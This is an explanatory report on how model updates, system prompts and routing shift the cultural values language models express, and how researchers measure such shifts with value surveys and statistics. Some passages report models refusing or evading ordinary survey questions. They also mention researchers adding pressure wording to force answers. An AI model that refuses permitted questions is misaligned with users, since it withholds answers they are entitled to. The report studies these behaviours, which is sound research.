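# Do fine-tuning and model updates shift the cultural values a model expresses?

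## What it means for a model's expressed values to change

Large language models, which underlie assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text in reply to a prompt. People ask them about matters on which societies disagree, such as religion, family, authority and immigration. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how a model's expressed values can change with the question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", which a model answers neutrally early in its training but in favour of immigration after further training. The people who compile the data for that further training mostly want a model that follows instructions, and may not have intended to change its answers about immigration.

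### Expressed values and default answers

Expressed values are the value positions that appear in a model's answers. The term does not imply that the model holds those positions inwardly. A model might give pro-immigration answers because it imitates the writers of its training text, because training favoured agreeable replies, or because something inside it works rather like a conviction. A test based only on the answers would produce the same score in all three cases.

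Bhatia and colleagues go a little further. They treat values as hidden positions that underlie the answers, and they compare their approach with the theory of revealed preferences, in which economists infer what people want from what they choose. Their measurement, though, needs only the text. For each topic they collect questions, have the model answer each one five times, and use a second model to estimate how likely each answer is to count as support, neutrality or opposition. The average of those estimates is the model's value on the topic:

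$$v_\theta(T) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p(s \mid x, y, T)\,]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model, $T$ the topic, $x$ a question, $y$ an answer and $s$ one of the three stances. In a hypothetical example, a model might score 0.2 for support, 0.7 for neutrality and 0.1 for opposition before a training step, and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 after it. Support has then risen by 0.3 and neutrality has fallen by the same amount.

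A value shift is a difference of this sort, larger than measurement noise, between two models, two released versions or two checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). A model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently even when it hasn't changed. Some papers, including *Value Drifts*, call a value shift "value drift".

Whose view the prompt asks for also matters. A default answer is what a model produces when the prompt names no country, persona or point of view. If the prompt instead says "answer as a farmer in rural Egypt would", the answer is evidence of steerability, which is how well a model can express a specified point of view. An update can change one without the other. For example, it could leave the default answer on divorce unchanged but make the answer given as the Egyptian farmer a caricature. Researchers who compare models with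 the World Values Survey, a long-running survey of people in many countries, may test either one, and their results are comparable only if the prompts asked for the same thing.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs a political test that falls somewhere between the two. It consists of 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair made up of the same request from opposite political perspectives. Another Claude model grades whether both requests received answers of similar depth and quality. A model could do well on this test and still have a clear default position.

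### The stages of training

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably answer questions, so Bhatia and colleagues add the word "Response:" after each question to encourage an answer. The pretraining text is full of opinions, and the model may well acquire some values from it. Bhatia and colleagues do not study pretraining, so they cannot separate its contribution from the effect of later training.

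Post-training is all the training that follows the base model. It typically begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches the model to imitate example answers by raising the probability of the answer paired with each instruction in the dataset. Whoever writes or selects those answers also selects the positions they contain, intentionally or not. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists two limitations of one such effort that bear directly on culture: the people who supplied the examples were not representative, and almost all of the data was in English.

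Preference optimisation usually comes next. It trains a model to favour answers that people or other models preferred or scored higher. Developers have several methods for this:

- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses a separate reward model, which learns from comparisons of answers to give each answer a score. The language model then writes answers of its own, and training adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) towards high scores, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.
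- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no reward model. It works directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, while still using the starting model as a reference.
- Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) drops that reference as well, and asks only that the preferred answer beat the rejected one by a set margin.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to one prompt and learns from the differences between their rewards.

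Developers choose what counts as a better answer. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) names helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty and style as typical aims. The sequence of methods also varies. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares five sequences built from SFT, DPO and GRPO. All five start with SFT because the model must first learn to answer with an option number where the test requires one.

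Training can continue after release. For example, a bank might fine-tune a commercial model on its own past replies to customers. Some methods leave the original weights unchanged and train only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that fine-tuning in one domain can change answers in others. The bank also still depends on the developer, which can shut down the fine-tuned model. *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, lists customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 and o4-mini among the shutdowns in 2026.

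Developers use distillation to make smaller and cheaper models by training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Liu and colleagues gave teacher models a leaning towards one demographic group's opinions and found that students acquired it even when the distillation data contained no explicit opinion questions. This is a particular concern for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because other developers often train them further or distil them. Those developers could inherit a value position without intending to.

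### What users call an update

Someone who notices that ChatGPT answers differently this month will probably conclude that OpenAI has updated the model. An update could mean several things, some of which involve no training.

The developer may have deployed new weights. In mid-2025 OpenAI released a new snapshot of its o4-mini model, meaning a dated version offered under a fixed identifier. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update was meant to improve the length of answers, but within a week the company announced that it was withdrawing the snapshot because its monitoring tools had detected an increase in content flags. So an update aimed at length coincided with a change in what the model wrote, or at least in how much of it was flagged.

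A developer or deployer can also change a model's answers without training it by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's message. OpenAI did this in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Companies do not always want these changes. In 2025, modified system prompts reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok three times, and Chauvin and colleagues report that xAI blamed two of these incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

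A product's answers can also change when the system around the model changes. Claude Fable 5 has a filter that detects certain biology requests and hands them to a different model, Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a revision of that filter that cut these handovers by about 85% in the company's tests. Many users therefore began to get answers from Fable 5 to requests that Opus 5 would previously have answered, under the same product name. Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) explain in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* that GPT-5 has, from the start, combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them, which makes it hard to say where "the model" ends and the deployed system begins. The time a model spends reasoning is also a setting. OpenAI lowered it for some GPT-5.2 users in January 2026, lowered it for others by mistake,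 and corrected the mistake in February.

Finally, the same name may come to refer to a different model. An alias is a model name that the developer can point to a newer version. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company released an alias called "chat-latest" in May 2026 and repointed it in June, August and October. In June the alias referred to the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, and by August it was described as the latest model available to certain paying subscribers. A researcher who used the name in both months could have tested two different models without changing any code.

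A model's name does not reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot with fixed weights. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias, while "claude-sonnet-4-6", which has the same format, is a snapshot. Developers who want consistent behaviour can keep using the same snapshot, a practice called pinning, which OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* strongly recommends for production applications. However, Anthropic states that the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a snapshot can still change, and that this occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour.

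*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes "version drift", in which the name still refers to the same model but the provider serves it differently, from "product drift", in which the provider has replaced or removed the model behind the name. Either kind of drift could produce a value shift, though neither term refers to values.

### Why outsiders often cannot tell which change occurred

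In October 2026, Facchini read the public documentation and terms of five model developers and one hosting company. When these companies disclosed a change, they did so on a website, not in the model's response. For example, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash that month and announced it in a changelog. Some changes go unannounced. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic at first covertly limited what Claude Fable 5 would do for AI research, then dropped the policy after researchers and developers objected.

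*API-TAIL* (2026) explains that a provider could send one request in ten to a cheaper model and no single response would reveal it. Detection takes statistics over many requests. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used log probabilities, which measure how likely a model was to choose each possible next word or word fragment. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) and compared the log probabilities over time. In laboratory trials, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Across the 189 endpoints, it flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. The researchers asked four of the companies what had happened. Two did not reply and two declined to give details.

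The method cannot distinguish a model update from a change of hardware or software, so it could not fill in what the companies left out. It also works only where a provider returns log probabilities, which OpenAI does not do for GPT-6 Astra. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduced an alternative that needs only the output text. It looks for prompts on which two continuations are almost equally likely, because a tiny change in the model can then change which one it produces. But the test requires setting the model's randomness to its minimum, and GPT-6 Astra does not accept custom values for that setting.

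### Whether answers changed, why, and whether it matters

Facchini's own audit shows how differently these three questions can turn out. In September 2025 and again a year later, OpenAI's snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 decided how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. By the second run, the extra money for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. The cause remained unknown. OpenAI says that its serving configuration changes a few times a year and can affect output, but no document ties such a change to this result. A fund relying on the model would still have favoured the same group of founders, but by a smaller margin.

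Different kinds of evidence suit each question. Giving the same survey to an old and a new version can show that their answers differ, but the versions usually differ in so many ways that the survey cannot identify the cause. Controlled training experiments can identify it because researchers vary the data or the method and hold the rest constant. However, these experiments use small open models, and their results do not show what a company did to its own product. Whether a shift matters in use depends on what people ask. A model may move several points on a multiple-choice question about immigration and still give the same help with a visa application. A revised filter can also change the answers many people receive without changing any survey score.

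## How a survey of people is used to measure a model

To find out whether two versions of a model express different values, researchers need a fixed set of questions and a way to turn the answers into numbers. Most take the questions from surveys of people. These surveys come with data on how people in many countries answered, so researchers can compare a model's answers with those of people in Finland or Jordan, as well as with those of the model's earlier version.

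### The World Values Survey

*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 studies that gave questionnaires to language models. The World Values Survey (WVS) was the most common, used in nine of them. The WVS grew out of the European Values Study and began in 1981 under Ronald Inglehart, a political scientist at the University of Michigan. It runs in rounds called waves, about every five years. Wave 7 ran from 2017 to 2022, with a late addition from India in 2023. Wave 8 began in January 2024 and is planned to end in 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*. The model studies described below use wave 7 or earlier, so most of their human answers date from 2022 or before.

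Researchers often merge the WVS with the European Values Study, which asks many of the same questions. The merged dataset, the Integrated Values Surveys (IVS), covers 118 countries and territories in 466 surveys, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*.

In each country, a national team draws a representative sample of adults living in private households, whatever their citizenship or language. For wave 7, the World Values Survey required an effective sample of at least 1,200 people, or 1,000 in countries with fewer than two million inhabitants. Most interviews are face to face. The master questionnaire is in English, and each team must translate it into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks.

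The survey's translations don't always match the English version. Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, had native speakers compare them. In the English questionnaire, children suffer "when a mother works for pay", but in the Vietnamese one they suffer when she spends too much time working. The Hausa version uses a word for terrorism where the English refers to crime. Some of the difference between two countries' answers, or between a country's answers and those of a model questioned in English, could therefore come from the wording.

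### The ten questions behind the cultural map

Wave 7 has 259 core questions. Inglehart and the political scientist Christian Welzel used ten questions from the survey to build the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which places each country on two axes. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance, participation and quality of life. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, which stress religion, authority and national pride, to secular-rational values. The table groups the questions by axis, as *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) does.

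| Axis | Question in plain words | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Survival to self-expression | How happy are you? | 1 (very) to 4 (not at all) |
| | Can you trust most people, or must you be very careful? | One of two options |
| | Have you signed a petition, might you, or would you never? | One of three options |
| | How justifiable is homosexuality? | 1 (never) to 10 (always) |
| | Which two national goals matter most: order, more say for the people, fighting rising prices, or free speech? | Two choices, in order |
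| Traditional to secular-rational | How important is God in your life? | 1 (not at all) to 10 (very) |
| | How justifiable is abortion? | 1 (never) to 10 (always) |
| | How proud are you of your nationality? | 1 (very) to 4 (not at all) |
| | Would more respect for authority be good, bad, or don't you mind? | One of three options |
| | Which qualities should children learn at home? | Up to five from a list of eleven |

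Several of these questions are odd ones to ask a model, which has no nationality to be proud of and has never signed a petition. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) handles this with the prompt "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." The prompt names no country, so the result is close to a default answer, but it still asks the model to play a person. Libovický instead left out questions about personal experience and reworded others, for example replacing "your life" with "human life". These changes make the questions more sensible for a model but less like the ones people answered.

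### From ten answers to a point on the map

Tao and colleagues asked the model each question with ten different wordings of the instruction, replacing "average human being" with "typical person", "individual", "world citizen" and so on. They told it to answer with only a score or an option, and set its randomness to the minimum.

Researchers then convert the answers to numbers. Most are already numbers or options that can be numbered. The two national goals become an index from 1 to 3, which rises with each choice of free speech or more say for the people. Only four of the eleven children's qualities count. Independence and determination move the score in one direction, and religious faith and obedience move it in the other. A refusal can't be converted, and a model with even one missing answer can't be given a position. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo to answer as someone from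 Libya, it refused to answer the question about homosexuality under all ten wordings, so they could not give it a position.

A difference of one point means more on a four-point scale than on a ten-point scale, so the answers also need a common unit. For question $j$, the researcher takes the model's answer $r_j$, subtracts the average of the country means, $\mu_j$, and divides by their standard deviation, $\sigma_j$, a measure of how widely they spread:

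$$z_j = \frac{r_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Suppose countries' mean answers to the question about homosexuality averaged 4, with a standard deviation of 2. A model that answered 8 would score 2, because its answer is two standard deviations above that average.

Ten standardised scores are still too many to plot. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces them to two. Each country can be thought of as a point in a space with ten dimensions, one for each question. The points form a pattern because some answers go together: countries where people rate God as very important also tend to have more national pride and less acceptance of abortion. PCA finds the direction along which the countries differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining difference. Each direction is a list of ten weights, and a country's position along it is a weighted sum of its scores:

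$$PC_1 = \sum_{j=1}^{10} w_{1j}\,z_j \qquad PC_2 = \sum_{j=1}^{10} w_{2j}\,z_j$$

The weights come entirely from the human data. The researcher applies them to the model's ten scores as if the model were one more country, then rescales the results to match the published map:

$$x = 1.81 \cdot PC_1 + 0.38 \qquad y = 1.61 \cdot PC_2 - 0.01$$

A higher $x$ means more self-expression values, and a higher $y$ means more secular-rational values. The model's position is the average of the points calculated for each wording.

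Researchers differ over which human data to fit. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) fitted the PCA to the means of 88 countries, as described here. Tao and colleagues fitted it to individual respondents, then averaged their positions by country. They also rotated the two axes, a common step that makes each one easier to interpret. Individuals vary much more than country means do, so the same answer from a model can get a moderate score on a map fitted to individuals and an extreme score on one fitted to country means.

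### What a distance on the map means

Nguyen and Ahmad's version of the map has GPT-4o at (3.66, 0.18) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at (1.28, 0.39). The distance between them is the length of the straight line joining the two points:

$$d = \sqrt{(3.66-1.28)^2 + (0.18-0.39)^2} = \sqrt{5.66+0.04} \approx 2.39$$

The gap of 2.39 between the two models is nearly all horizontal. GPT-4o's answers lean much further towards self-expression, while the two models are almost level on the traditional to secular-rational axis. Tao and colleagues found GPT-4o 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan on their own version of the map, so a gap of 2.39 is probably large, though the two versions may not use exactly the same unit.

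Units can differ far more than that, so a distance means little unless we know which map it was measured on. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) weights every standardised component of an axis equally instead of using PCA. On its map, countries lie within about 0.7 units of the centre on each axis, so no two countries could be 2.39 units apart.

The distance also does not show which answers differ. Each coordinate is a weighted sum, so a change in one answer can move a model a long way. Suppose the question about homosexuality had a weight of 0.3 on the horizontal axis and a standard deviation of 2. A model that changed its answer from 6 to 10, which is two standard deviations, would move by $1.81 \times 0.3 \times 2$, or about 1.1 units, even if its other nine answers stayed the same. Changes can also cancel out, as when a new version expresses more trust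 in people and less acceptance of homosexuality and ends up with the same coordinates as the old one. Anyone looking for a value shift should therefore compare the ten answers as well as the two coordinates.

The map captures only part of how people differ, since its two components account for 39% of the variation in people's answers to the ten questions in Tao and colleagues' analysis. GPT-4o's closeness to Finland therefore means that the two have similar summary scores, but GPT-4o could still answer particular questions quite differently from most Finns. No position on the map is better than another, and *Measuring the Machine* (2026) recommends reading the map as a picture of similarities between societies.

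### A country's average and a model's answer

A country's position is an average over people who disagree. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) gives the example of Andorra, where the WVS asked people how interested they were in politics. About 15% were very interested, 29% somewhat, 28% not very and 28% not at all. If these answers are scored from 1 (very) to 4 (not at all), the mean is 2.68. A model that always answered 3 would be close to that mean but would match only 28% of respondents.

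The mismatch is worse where opinion is polarised. If half a country rated abortion 1 and half rated it 10, the mean would be 5.5, and a model that always answered 5 or 6 would appear to match the country closely even though nobody there gave either answer.

A country can average 10, the top of the scale, on the justifiability of homosexuality only if every respondent answers 10, whereas a model only has to give one answer. Nguyen and Ahmad found that GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two smaller models all consistently answered 10. Several answers at the ends of scales can put a model where no country could realistically be.

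Some models seem to fall outside the range of all countries. Nguyen and Ahmad's plot of 88 countries stops at $y = 2.6$, and two small Chinese models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, are above it at 3.77 and 3.96. GPT-4o-mini is probably outside as well, because its $x$ of 6.05 is far to the right of GPT-4o, which is already close to Finland on Tao and colleagues' map. Such a model still has a nearest country, but may be too far from it for the comparison to be useful. Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Which Humans?* with a broader set of psychological measures. They found that models' answers were an outlier compared with data from people around the world.

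### Other ways to score an answer

The procedure above takes one short answer per prompt, although a model could usually have given others, so some researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each option. Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022), in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, did this with older models that fill in blanks. They turned survey questions into sentences such as "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ___" and subtracted the log probability of "unimportant" from that of "important".

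The probabilities a model assigns to the answer options can reveal changes that single answers do not. Suppose the probability of "agree" falls from 90% to 60% after an update. A test that records only the most likely answer finds no change, because that answer is still "agree". A much smaller fall, from 51% to 49%, would reverse the recorded answer. But many companies do not provide these probabilities, and the probabilities usually cover only the first word or symbol of a reply, whereas people mostly read whole paragraphs.

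Sampling is an alternative that needs only the model's text. The researcher asks the same question many times and counts the answers. Libovický compared sampling with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next word, on 143 WVS questions and four small open models. The measure was the squared difference between the model's average answer and a country's, with every scale converted to run from 0 to 1. By this measure, the United States and Britain differ by 0.009, and Germany and Iran by 0.069. When a small Mistral model gave its reasons before its answer, it differed from the United States by 0.022 with sampling and by 0.188 with greedy decoding. The model therefore looked like another Western country when sampled, but greedy decoding put it more than twice as far from the United States as Iran is from Germany. If one version of a model were scored with sampling and another with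 greedy decoding, researchers could easily mistake the effect of the method for a value shift.

Libovický treated each sampled conversation as one survey respondent. Daryani and colleagues object that variation between a model's replies need not represent variation between people, and Libovický's own results give some support to that objection. People's opinions on different questions are often linked. For example, those who want a larger public role for religion may also be more likely to want mothers of young children to stay at home. Libovický measured how far the pattern of these links in a model's answers differed from the pattern in a country's. The difference between two countries ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. For the Mistral model it was 1.62, with the same settings that had brought its average answers so close to Americans'. Its answers were also more strongly linked to one another than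 people's are.

Daryani and colleagues instead asked each model to state the percentage of people who would choose each option. This can capture much more variety than repeated single answers. When *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) compared the two methods on travel destinations, 300 single choices by Llama-3.3-70B produced two destinations, while one request for a full distribution produced 35. But a model asked for a distribution is predicting how people would answer, so its response is better evidence of what it knows about a society, or of its steerability, than of its default answers.

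All of these methods restrict the model to prewritten options. Researchers can instead let it answer freely and have a second model, the judge, classify the text, as Bhatia and colleagues did with questions about immigration. Free text is closer to what users see, and it lets a model qualify its answer or give several views. Libovický cites earlier work that found survey answers inconsistent with what models write when they answer freely. But the judge also makes errors. If its developer updates it between two rounds of testing, the scores could change even though the tested model has not, so researchers need to keep the judge fixed or have it rescore the old answers.

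The rule for turning answers into a score also affects the result. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) scores a population by the share of people who take the affirmative side, which ignores how strongly they feel. Kazemi and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the country's average by at least half of that average. Under this rule, an answer of 3 is wrong when the country's average is 2, but an answer of 5 is not wrong when the average is 8, even though it is three times as far off.

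### Hofstede's dimensions, OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA

The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede developed a rival description of national cultures from a survey of 116,000 IBM employees in 40 countries. Its present form has 24 questions and six dimensions:

- power distance, or acceptance of unequal power
- individualism
- uncertainty avoidance, or discomfort with ambiguity
- masculinity, Hofstede's term for an emphasis on competition and achievement
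- long-term orientation
- indulgence, as opposed to restraint

The score for each dimension is calculated with a formula from the answers to four of the questions. Arora and colleagues note that critics object to treating a country as a single culture and question whether the approach is still current. The first objection also applies to the cultural map.

Santurkar and colleagues introduced OpinionQA in 2023 to compare models with demographic groups in the United States, using questions from public opinion surveys. GlobalOpinionQA, from Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, extends the comparison to other countries with questions from the WVS and the Pew Global Attitudes Survey. Both compare a model's distribution over the answer options with a population's, one question at a time, without reducing the answers to a map. Both originally took the model's distribution from the probabilities it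 assigned to the options.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, give the formula for OpinionQA's alignment score:

$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{WD(D_M(q),\,D_c(q))}{N-1}\right)$$

Here $Q$ is the set of questions, $N$ is the number of options for a question, and $D_M$ and $D_c$ are the distributions for the model and the country. $WD$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement along the scale that would turn one distribution into the other. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

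On the Andorran question about politics, for example, 15% of respondents would have to move two steps and 57% would have to move one to match a model that always answers 3. The distance is therefore 0.87 and the score is 0.71. A model that assigned 25% to every option would score 0.94, even if it had no information about Andorra. Flat guesses like this do worse on questions where most people agree, but a high score still needs to be compared with the score of a flat guess. When Liu, Kaneko and Chu applied the same formula to stated distributions on 144 WVS questions, GPT-5 had the highest average score of the models they tested, at 0.86. Without a flat guess's score on the same questions, it is hard to know how much of that 0.86 reflects information about the countries concerned.

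## How far answers move when the model has not changed

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave one answer to the cultural map's question about homosexuality when the prompt told it to be "an average human being", and a different answer under 25 of 29 other prompts. The prompts differed only in tone and in phrases such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen". A researcher who used one of them before an update and another after it could easily have mistaken the difference for a value shift. We therefore need to know how much a single version's answers vary before we compare two versions.

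### The noise-to-signal ratio

The Claude example comes from Nguyen and Ahmad, who measured this variation in 12 models using the ten questions behind the map. To measure the effect of chance, they asked each question ten times with the same prompt but different seeds, the numbers that fix a model's random choices. To measure the effect of wording, they asked each question under 30 system prompts, which combined ten descriptions of the respondent with three tones. The standard prompts only introduced the question, the friendly ones invited the model to share its thoughts, and the "combative" ones told it to answer directly and decisively.

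For each model $m$ and question $q$, they then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

$$\text{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

The two terms in the numerator are the standard deviations of the model's answers across seeds and across prompts. The denominator is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to the question. Despite its label, it measures differences between models and uses no human data. When the ratio exceeds 1, a model's answers vary more than the averages differ between models, so a single answer is weak evidence of how that model compares with the rest.

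Suppose a model's answers have a spread of 0.4 across seeds and 0.9 across prompts, and the spread between models is 1.0. The ratio is $(0.4 + 0.9)/1.0 = 1.3$, and the model fails. But independent sources of variation usually combine as the root of the sum of their squares, which gives a ratio of $\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.9^2}/1.0 = 0.98$, and the model passes. In real data, Phi3-Mini's ratio for the question about homosexuality is likewise 1.35 by addition and 0.95 by root sum of squares. Nguyen and Ahmad chose addition as a conservative upper bound on the noise, but this also makes more pairs fail.

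By their method, the ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 model-question pairs (42%) and exceeded 2 for 14. Another three pairs had no ratio because the models refused to answer.

| Model | Median ratio | Questions with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.00 | 2 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.25 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | 1 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 | 4 of 10 |
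| AceGPT-7B | 0.93 | 4 of 9 |
| Phi3-Mini | 0.99 | 5 of 10 |
| Gemma2-2B | 1.10 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 1.14 | 6 of 10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 1.34 | 4 of 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.54 | 7 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 1.65 | 9 of 10 |

Larger models did not reliably give more consistent answers. GPT-4o was among the less consistent models and GPT-4o-mini among the most consistent, although both answered the same prompts. Claude's measured variation is probably too low, because Anthropic's interface has no seed setting and the researchers recorded its variation across seeds as zero.

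The median ratio also varied by question. It was highest for abortion, at 1.38, and zero for the index of children's qualities. A small rewording could also change the ratio. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" instead of using the survey's own wording, the median ratio for that question was 1.45 rather than 0.95.

A low ratio does not always mean a steady model, because the spread between models is in the denominator. Claude's answers about homosexuality had a spread of 1.23 points across prompts, but its ratio was only 0.57 because the models disagreed so much on that question. The same answers would have given Claude a higher ratio in a more similar group of models.

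Changes of tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, slightly more than the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The same changes moved Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11. The movement was partly systematic, since both the friendly and the combative tone pushed models, on average, towards self-expression and secular-rational values.

### Telling a value shift from noise

A ratio above 1 does not make an update's effects undetectable. The ratio describes how much single answers vary, and an average of many answers varies much less. If a model's answers have a spread of 0.9 across wordings, the average over 30 independent wordings has a standard error, or typical error, of

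$$\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{30}} \approx 0.16$$

If two versions each have that standard error, the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.23. A shift of half a point would be a little more than twice that, which is roughly the conventional threshold for ruling out chance. The model from the earlier example, with its ratio of 1.3, could therefore show a clear value shift of half a point.

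This calculation assumes that the 30 wordings are independent, and Nguyen and Ahmad's are not. They come in three tones, with ten prompts in each. If a model reacts to the combative tone, it will probably react in all ten combative prompts, so the ten answers are partly repetitions of one another. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) discuss in *GYROval*:

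$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(n-1)$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers in the same group. With ten prompts per tone and an invented correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The 30 prompts carry about as much information as five or six independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.16 to about 0.39, so a half-point shift would no longer be clearly distinguishable from noise. A researcher who wants to know how a model answers across tones in general would learn more by adding tones than by adding descriptions of the respondent.

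Repeating the same prompt can help even less. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models 225 short scenarios, each with two acceptable courses of action, and asked most models about each scenario 30 times. They set the randomness to its minimum, so a model's repeated answers were nearly always the same. Treating all 6,750 answers from one model as independent would underestimate the standard error by a factor of about 5.5. When the team compared answers in English and Russian, 11 of 22 differences were statistically significant if every answer counted separately. If each scenario counted only once, none was significant after the usual correction for multiple comparisons.

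Both versions also need the same prompts. If the old version of Mistral-7B had received the standard tone and the new one the tone that moved it most, the comparison would show a shift of 2.41 units even with identical weights. Shared prompts also make the test more sensitive, because each wording affects both versions and much of its effect cancels out when we subtract one answer from the other. Suppose the new version scores half a point higher on average across 30 independent wordings, and the 30 differences have a standard deviation of 0.4. Their average then has a standard error of 0.07, compared with 0.23 when we ignore the pairing. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends these question-by-question differences for any comparison of two models. An update might still make a model more sensitive to a combative tone, and then the differences would depend on the choice of tones.

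*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines paired comparisons with several other safeguards. Adapted to a value survey, a test along these lines would go as follows:

1. Fix the questions, wordings, answer order, randomness setting and scoring rule before testing either version.
2. Give both versions the same prompts, and average the difference between their answers for each question.
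3. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole questions, because paraphrases of one question are not independent.
4. Compare two samples from the same version. Any difference in this null test is noise, and the difference between versions has to be clearly larger.
5. Decide in advance how small a difference would count as no meaningful change.

The resampling in step 3 is appropriate for claims about values in general, where the questions are a sample of those a researcher might have asked. To test a claim about a single question, such as one on abortion, a researcher needs many wordings of that question instead. A researcher who tests ten questions separately at the usual 5% level has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent.

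The null test can also make a model's answers look more stable than they are. Didenko and colleagues split each model's repeated answers into two groups, which differed by at most 0.0013 on a scale from 0 to 1. That shows only that the models answered consistently when the prompt stayed the same. A null test that gave the same model two different sets of wordings would measure variation caused by wording, which matters more here. Lowering the randomness doesn't solve this either, because it only hides a model's less likely answers, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against doing it to reduce variation.

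The fifth step matters when a test detects no shift. With a standard error of 0.39, a test would usually miss a real shift of half a point, so a developer could not fairly report that an update had left the model's expressed values unchanged.

### Forced choices and answer formats

Much of the concern about answer formats dates from the models of 2023. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) studied the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire with 62 propositions and four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Ten of 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models had instructed them to choose one of the four. When Röttger and colleagues left that instruction out, four of their ten models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant, a version of Mistral 7B, gave none for about a quarter of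 the propositions. The researchers read 100 of the invalid answers. The model wrote that it could not express an opinion in 95 of them and gave arguments for both sides in 63.

The team then tried to force the models to answer, in some prompts by adding "or I will lose my job". GPT-3.5 mostly complied, GPT-4 almost never did, and the Llama 2 models stopped answering when the prompt mentioned such consequences. Small changes in wording also changed the answers. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion rather than say how it "perceives" a proposition moved it further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart, though it stayed in the left-libertarian quarter.

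Answers changed again when the researchers asked for free text, in the form of blog posts and opinion pieces that took a clear stance. GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed with 19 propositions that it had mostly agreed with under multiple choice, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition, which suggests that the multiple-choice format encouraged agreement.

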